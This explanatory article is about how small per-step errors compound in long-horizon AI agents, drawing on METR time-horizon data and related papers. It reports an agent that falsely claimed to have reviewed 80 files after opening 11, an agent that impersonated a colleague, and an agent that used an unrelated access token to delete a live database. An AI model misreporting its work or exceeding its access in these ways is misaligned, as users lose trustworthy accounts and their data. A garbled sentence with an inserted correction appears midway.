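# How small per-step sloppiness compounds into failure in long-horizon AI agents

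## How can an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step fail most long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The action may be a terminal command, a file edit, a web search or a message. Agents now do this for hundreds of steps with little supervision, and over that many steps, an error rate too low to notice in a short exchange can make most attempts fail. Researchers call this the compounding of errors. Some of the errors occur because the task is too hard for the model. Others look more like carelessness, because the agent could have done the step correctly but didn't.

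*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports an example of carelessness that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described to Fortune. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through each of 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user found that it had opened only 11. This is a secondhand anecdote, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. But opening a file is one of the easiest things a coding agent does, so lack of skill is very unlikely to be the explanation, though a limit in the software around the model might be. Nolan adds that gaps like this matter more in agents than in chatbots, because a person in a chat reads each reply and can correct it on the spot, whereas an agent may run for hours with nobody there to notice that it has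 skipped something.

### Slips, skipped checks and untested assumptions

A step is one cycle of thought, action and observed result. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its recorded sequence of steps is the log, or trajectory. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its memory and keeps the loop of steps going. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the model and harness together, so a figure like "99% per step" describes the two together. The guide also separates the outcome of a run from the agent's own account of it, which differed by 69 files in Russell's story. For example, an agent may finish by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

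Sloppiness can enter a run as a slip (a step that introduces an error), a skipped check (the agent could have verified something but didn't), or an untested assumption (a belief that later steps rely on but no step has confirmed).

All of these occur in the running example of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Sending the message to the wrong person was a slip. The agent then made an untested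 assumption that Alex had received it. On any turn it spent waiting, it could have looked at the chat to see where the message had gone, and the evidence appeared twice in results that it read.

A wrong assumption can also do all its damage in one step. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy where mistakes are supposed to be harmless, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. In a later explanation quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating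 Guardrails*, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not read the cloud provider's documentation. PocketOS had an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026), *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, though the provider later recovered the data.

When the founder asked what had happened, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." This confession is weaker evidence than a log, which would record the documents the agent had opened before it issued the command. Models write such confessions when asked, and Live Science notes that agents can write what will appease the user.

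### The arithmetic of a long run

Suppose a task needs N steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of what came before. The probabilities multiply, so the agent completes the task with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and about 5% for 300. It falls below one half at 69 steps, so under these assumptions an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step fails most tasks of that length or longer.

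The formula's assumptions hold better for some tasks than for others. If the agent in Russell's story had opened all 80 files and handled each correctly 99% of the time, it would have returned a flawless review in only 45% of runs. But a review that misses one defect is still mostly useful, whereas a chain of 80 database changes with a wrong one near the beginning may be useless. The formula gives the chance of a run with no errors, which is the chance of success only when a single error spoils the result.

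To find how long a run can be before its chance of success drops to some level s, set p^N = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives N ln(p) = ln(s), and so

N = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state this as a proposition and call the result the horizon length. Some values:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Success over 100 steps |
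|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 14 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 11 | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 99% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely register in a test of single steps, but it makes the 50% length about ten times as long. That length depends on the error rate, e = 1 − p. For small e, ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e, so the 50% length is about 0.69/e, and cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the length by about ten. The effect of a one-point gain therefore depends on the starting accuracy. Going from 80% to 81% adds only about a fifth of a step to the 50% length, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it.

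Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this. If developers keep halving the error rate, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, each round adds less accuracy per step than the one before, and scores on a benchmark of short questions will level off. But the length of task the model can complete doubles each time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the same arithmetic as a warning. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* quotes him saying in 2025 that a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", until it is a matter of chance whether the answer is right. Taken literally, the formula gives a much lower chance of success, since 0.99^5000 is roughly 10^−22.

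A step has no natural size, so N depends on how the task is divided. If someone splits every step into two equal halves, N doubles, and p has to rise from 0.99 to about 0.995 to describe the same agent. A per-step accuracy therefore means little until we know what its author counted as a step. N also depends on the agent's errors. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long log may be a result of errors as much as a cause of them.

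### Where habits enter the formula

An agent that makes few errors and one that makes many but catches them can have the same p. The following illustration separates error rate from catch rate, using round numbers that are not measurements.

Let q be the slip rate, the chance that a step introduces an error before any checking. Let c be the checking rate, which is how often the agent verifies a step when it has the chance to. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that a check finds an error that is there. A slip survives if the agent does not check, which happens with probability 1 − c, or if it checks and misses the error, which happens with probability c(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − cd. If the agent repairs every slip that it detects, its effective error rate per step is

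q(1 − cd),

and this takes the place of 1 − p in the earlier formula.

| Slip rate q | Checking rate c | Detection rate d | Effective error rate | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | – | 3% | 5% |
| 3% | 100% | 90% | 0.3% | 74% |
| 3% | 50% | 90% | 1.65% | 19% |
| 3% | 50% | 100% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 3% | 90% | 50% | 1.65% | 19% |
| 1.65% | 0 | – | 1.65% | 19% |

An agent that slips on 3% of its steps and never checks its work completes a 100-step task 5% of the time. If it checks every step and catches nine slips in ten, it succeeds 74% of the time. If the same agent checks only half the steps, equally well, it succeeds 19% of the time, so skipping half the checks loses about three quarters of its successes. Even perfect checks on half the steps would raise its success rate only to 22%, because every slip on the other half would get through.

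The checking rate and the detection rate appear in the formula only as a product, so they are hard to tell apart from the success rate alone. Three rows of the table have the same success rate of 19%. One agent checks half its steps with good checks, another checks nearly every step with poor ones, and the third never checks but slips less. What would help one of these agents would do little for another, so one has to read the logs to find out which kind of agent it is.

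Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, did so for ten command-line agents. They located the point in each run where the agent first produced a complete solution, replayed the run up to that point, and graded the solution with the benchmark's official test. The agents then checked their solutions 99.5% of the time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. Failure to check was therefore rarely the problem, at least for finished solutions in the one harness the study used. The repair rate also shows that it is generous to assume that every detected slip gets repaired. Multiplying the three rates shows that the agents' own checking rescued about 30% of wrong solutions. If the same proportion held for single steps, which Luo and colleagues did not measure, the agent with the 3% slip rate would get through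 100 steps 12% of the time.

Checking can also do harm, because an agent may "correct" something that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a vendor's study of its own product, gives a fuller formula that allows for this. It has a catch rate k (which corresponds to cd above), a fix rate r for the errors caught, a false-alarm rate f for correct steps, and a breakage rate b, the chance that a needless correction damages a correct step. Per-step reliability with checking is then

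p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)kr,

and checking helps only if (1 − p)kr is greater than pfb. When f is zero and r is one, the error rate that remains is q(1 − cd) again. Take an agent that slips on 1% of steps and whose checks catch and fix half of those slips. It gains on one step in 200, and needless corrections cancel the whole gain if they break about one correct step in 200. The fewer slips an agent makes to begin with, the less its checks have to find and the more they have to spoil, so a habit that pays in a careless agent may cost a careful one.

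### LeCun's argument and the assumptions behind it

The formula was famous before anyone applied it to agents. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, used it to argue against autoregressive language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The lecture proposes a redesigned system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and searches for the sequence that best meets an objective.

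*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman in which LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself because its training pulls it back towards the truth.

Brando Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes a doubt like Fridman's precise. Miranda writes that the algebra is correct but rests on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. It is an empirical question whether these hold for a trained model working with a verifier, such as a program that checks each line of a proof and lets the model try again. If a model of errors that allows recovery fits the data better, the argument is wrong about the systems people use. The comparison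 that matters would then be between language models with and without a verifier, and LeCun's case for abandoning language models altogether would be much weaker. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not claim to have settled it.

The three assumptions are not equally important. The assumption of a constant error rate, for example, could be false without making long runs more likely to succeed. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small share of tokens, perhaps 5 to 10%, carries most of the risk, and that the rest become more predictable as the text grows. Something similar is plausible for agents, since of the 98 actions in the chat run above, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. But when errors are rare and independent, success depends almost entirely on the total risk over the run. If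 20 decisive steps in a 500-step run each fail 2% of the time, and the others never fail, the run succeeds 67% of the time, and so does a run with the same total risk spread evenly over all 500 steps. The odds improve only if the number of decisive steps grows more slowly than the run. If a 1,000-step run still has only 20 of them, success stays at 67% instead of falling to 45%. The paper does suppose that the number grows slowly, but it calls its account "a synthesis, not a derivation", and nobody had yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

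Errors may not be independent, for more than one reason. Some tasks are easier than others. If an agent never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks rather than the 37% that the formula gives. An error may also make later errors more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in some models. This doesn't change p^N if the first error is fatal, because the task has already failed. It lowers the success rate only when the run could otherwise have survived the first error.

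So most of the weight falls on the assumption that nothing can be undone. Theorists still make it: *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026 by *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026)

*(The sentence above came out garbled. The paragraph that begins "So most of the weight" should read as follows, and the section continues from it.)*

The prediction that most long tasks fail therefore depends mainly on the assumption that errors can't be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, but this is doubtful for agents, which can rerun a test or reopen a file. Wang and colleagues show how much the assumption matters with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated,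 and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% are clean after 100 steps, even though clean runs become contaminated at the same rate. These numbers are also illustrative, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes from agents' logs that long runs fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often.

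Even with recovery, success can still decline exponentially. In the model of Wang and colleagues, some contaminated runs are always becoming unrecoverable, so the share of clean runs eventually halves about every 150 steps, compared with every 23 without recovery. The share levels off, in this case at 89%, only if every error stays repairable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Measurements of how success falls with task length can test it, but an exponential curve would not by itself show that agents never recover from their mistakes.

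## Does success fall with task length as the arithmetic predicts?

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known data on how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert takes to do it, which avoids having to define the size of a step. But human time doesn't translate directly into agent steps, since an agent may write in a single step a program that takes a person an afternoon. METR's data can therefore show whether success declines in the shape that p^N predicts, but not what the accuracy per step is.

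### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

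An agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, and the scoring program marks each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers look for reward hacks, meaning runs that satisfied the scoring program without doing the task as intended. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR chooses to fit the data. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The chance of success is one half at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β means a more gradual decline and a wider gap between the two horizons.

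METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The estimates and how far to trust them

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the results. Its last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR employee.

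| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures for recent models are probably a little high. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting procedure, in which a penalty term had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 already includes it.

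From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed.

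The task set also has few hard tasks left. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article that relies on reporting by The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The tests below of how success falls with task length use earlier models, for which METR has published much more detail.

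### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. Suppose that in every minute of a task, as measured by human time, an agent has the same chance of failing, given that it has not failed yet. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

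2^(−t/h),

which is p^N with human minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon h is now a half-life, like that of a radioactive element.

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

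The model also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. With a doubling time of seven months, Ord estimates that agents reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap would be a little under two years.

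On this reading, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of about an hour, fails at a rate of 1.2% per human minute, and Opus 4.6 at about 0.1%. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The exponential decline is weaker evidence of poor recovery than it seems, because Wang and colleagues' model in the previous section also produced one, even though its agents recovered often.

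### Testing the half-life

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit roughly as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. An exponential has one parameter per agent and METR's curve has two, which Ord took as a reason to prefer the exponential. Ord did not formally test the fit, but called for such a test.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes, and Ord reasonably considers the difference to be within the noise. The fit is much worse for Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and the adjusted figures in METR's March note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of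 0.10. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours.

A Weibull curve, the standard generalisation of the exponential in survival analysis, can express how far each pair of horizons is from a constant hazard. It gives the chance of success as

exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard per minute falls as tasks get longer. The curve through both horizons has k = ln(0.322)/ln(r), where r is the ratio between them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives 0.83, which means that doubling a task's length lowers the hazard by 11%. For Opus 4.6 it gives 0.49, and doubling the length lowers the hazard by 30%.

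However, METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so their ratio depends only on the slope β, and the slope for Opus 4.6 is quite sensitive to its results on short tasks. METR showed this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The ratio rose to at least 0.22.

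Part of the departure from Ord's model comes from failures on tasks that should be trivial. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the benchmark, reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes. A constant hazard with a half-life of 12 hours predicts at least 99.6%, so Opus 4.6 failed these tasks at least five times as often as expected from its record on long tasks. People fail at trivial tasks too, and METR mentions research that suggests they do so 0.5% to 1% of the time.

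Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If some tasks recorded as long are really short, and some recorded as short are really long, success will seem to fall more gradually with length than it does. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It warns that the result is very uncertain.

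The next table applies the ratio test to several of METR's analyses. The ratios and shapes are calculated from METR's horizons, and "about" marks a horizon worked back from an adjusted figure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Weibull shape k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | – | – | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original estimate | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.6, usual curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |
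| Opus 4.6, same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Opus 4.6, Weibull curve, corrected for noise | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| The same, without public tasks | 5 h 13 min | 1 h 7 min | 0.21 | 0.74 |

The hazard falls with length in all of these analyses, but much less steeply in some than in others. The apparent change in slope between the second and third rows may be mostly noise, so it doesn't show that agents moved away from a constant hazard between 2025 and 2026. METR tested its curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results. The best predictions came from giving every model the same slope, which implies the same ratio, 0.19, for all of them.

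That result also weakens Ord's argument from simplicity. METR's shared-slope curve has one parameter per agent, like the exponential, plus one shared by all agents. In the same comparison, a Weibull curve, which Gus Hamilton had earlier fitted to METR's data, did about as well as METR's usual curve. METR did not include a plain exponential, so Ord's model still hasn't been tested directly. The available figures suggest that his model is a fair first approximation, but that it exaggerates how quickly success falls on long tasks and overestimates success on short ones.

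### Random slips or hard tasks

METR's data can't show that agents get steadier during a run, even if the hazard falls with task length. Each run adds only a pass or a failure to the curve, with no record of when the agent went wrong. The long tasks are also different from the short ones, so the curve compares separate tasks rather than tracking an agent through a run.

Ord points out that a mixture of tasks could produce a falling hazard even if each task had a constant one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half its tasks and three hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 50 minutes and its 80% horizon about 12.5 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the hazard is constant within each task. The overall hazard falls because the harder tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, while by three hours nearly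 all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models could solve it, then compared difficulty with human time. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard per minute were constant, an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes should solve 91% of 2-minute tasks and 25% of 30-minute tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the flat stretch. The flat stretch also makes it much easier to raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for it predicted held-out results better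 than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 of the paper's measures.

The repeated runs are a more direct problem for the idea of random slips. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run succeeded independently with the probability Ord's model gives, six runs would agree on no more than 7% of such tasks, but they agreed on about two thirds.

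Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the fitted success rates. Agreement in a handful of runs doesn't prove that an agent would always succeed or always fail, since an agent with a 90% chance of success will pass six out of six runs slightly more than half the time. But success clearly depends a great deal on features of the task other than its length.

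Running an agent again helps when its failures are random, but does little for a task it gets wrong every time. If failures near the horizon were random, three attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would produce at least one success 88% of the time. If the agent instead always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has even odds on the rest, three attempts produce a success on only 63% of the tasks.

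Consistent failure can result from carelessness as well as from a lack of ability. An agent that never tests its program on an empty file will fail whenever the scoring program runs that test, because it skipped the same check each time. The repeated runs count against the assumption that errors occur independently from run to run.

### The human comparison

METR's original study also plotted how often people succeeded at tasks of different lengths. Their success rate falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. According to Ord, people succeeded about 50% of the time at one and a half hours. With a constant hazard, that would fall to 25% at three hours, about 6% at six and about 0.4% at twelve, but the actual rate at twelve hours was still above 20%.

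One possible explanation, which Ord raises, is that people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord says a real difference of this kind would point to a notable inefficiency in current AI. But Ord also gives a more ordinary explanation: the human curve pools people of different skill. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the successes on long tasks would come mainly from the stronger people, so the pooled curve would flatten as it does with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. METR fits a separate curve for each model, so the agents' curves don't pool different skill levels, although they do mix tasks.

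The contrast is less striking with later models. A Weibull curve through the two human figures has a shape parameter of 0.4 or a little less, compared with 0.49 for the usual Opus 4.6 curve. The comparison is rough because the human points are at 50% and 20% success, while the agent's are at 80% and 50%. Still, anyone who takes the human curve as evidence of recovery should consider the same for Opus 4.6, and a mixture could produce either shape without recovery. People could also fail by giving up or running out of time, which is weak evidence of how often they make mistakes.

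### What the scoring program leaves out

METR counts a run as a success if an automatic scorer accepts it, so a run can contain a good deal of careless work and still pass, as long as none of it breaks a test. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software. The maintainers cited poor code quality or violations of the project's conventions. The source is a brief online summary, so this is weak evidence. Some of these faults may come from carelessness, such as not reading the contributors' guide, while others may concern expectations that nobody had written down.

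A stricter scoring standard can change an agent's horizon greatly even when its behaviour stays the same. If reviewers rejected half of the work that passed automatic tests at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time, and its 50% horizon would shrink to almost nothing. A horizon therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the agent, and one that is long under automatic tests may be very short under review.

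Recent results on less tidy work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the real work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This more plausibly reflects poor judgement than carelessness, so a drop under human review does not by itself measure sloppiness.

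The gap may be very large in ordinary use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's reports of their models' performance on internal work with METR horizons that others have extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation could be wrong, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of scoring. But they make it unwise to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over.

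### Why a horizon can't identify carelessness

METR calculates horizons from passes and failures alone, and many different faults can cause a failure. An agent that doesn't know how a library works gets the same mark as one that could have looked it up but didn't. METR's method also wouldn't distinguish between the three agents in the previous section that shared a 19% success rate.

METR's choice of tasks also leaves out some of the work where carelessness would be most obvious. METR wants each task to be a coherent whole that can't easily be divided among several workers. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By that rule, the file review in Russell's story is mostly a series of short tasks, so an agent that skips most of the files could still have a long time horizon.

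Very easy tasks would be more informative, because failures on them are less likely to come from a lack of skill. Studying them properly would require a horizon at 99% success, which METR does not report. METR says that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Opus 4.6 fails 2% of tasks of under four minutes. These failures may be the kind of slip that ruins long runs, but they may also come from faulty scoring or from tasks that are quick for a person and awkward for a language model. Someone would have to read the logs to tell which.

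## Do early mistakes make later ones more likely?

At every step, an agent reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors may be another error. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency self-conditioning, and their experiments show it clearly in models that answer without reasoning first. The reasoning models they tested did not show it, but there is little evidence about newer ones.

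Self-conditioning lowers the success rate only in runs that could have survived the first mistake, so its importance depends on how often agents recover.

### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task whose steps were all equally easy. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and stated the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total goes from 0 to 88 and then to 57. Because the model is given each step and all the information it needs, a wrong total is a failure to carry out the plan.

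The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all told to answer directly. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. The larger models went longer without a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made one in more than half its runs within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, that would mean errors on at least 4.5% of turns. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them. They began to fail when they had to keep a running total across turns, and failed faster when they also had to look up numbers.

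The experiment reports two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly on a given turn, starting from whatever total it stated before. If the total should be 57 but the model has said 60, and the next word is worth 10, then 70 counts as a correct turn. One slip therefore doesn't make every later turn wrong. Turn accuracy still fell as the runs got longer, whereas it would have stayed level if every turn carried the same risk of a mistake.

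The 15-turn result, however, can't be due to self-conditioning. It depends on when each run first goes wrong, and before then the model has no mistakes of its own to read.

### Planting mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy might fall because the text is getting longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same in each case, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

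Both explanations were partly right. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

Larger models stayed accurate over longer histories, but their size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but got worse when it contained errors. A larger model may therefore go longer before its first mistake but be no better at ignoring that mistake once it is in the history.

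Reasoning before answering did help. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that this training rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

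Gemma3 models still did worse after planted errors when asked to think step by step, although this comparison is less clean because the researchers had to write the flawed reasoning themselves. Telling models to recheck the total on each turn also helped little. Gemma3 did better at first, then ran out of room for the extra text. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

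Hiding all but the most recent turns worked much better. But this task suits that remedy unusually well, because the last total is all the model needs from earlier turns.

Planted errors may also differ from the errors a model makes itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial errors learned to correct those reliably, but not their own. The result is about training, so it doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that their effect is the same size when the errors are the model's own.

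The researchers had only indirect evidence for more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, but an agent can also do that simply because it is stuck on something too hard for it.

### What is known about newer models

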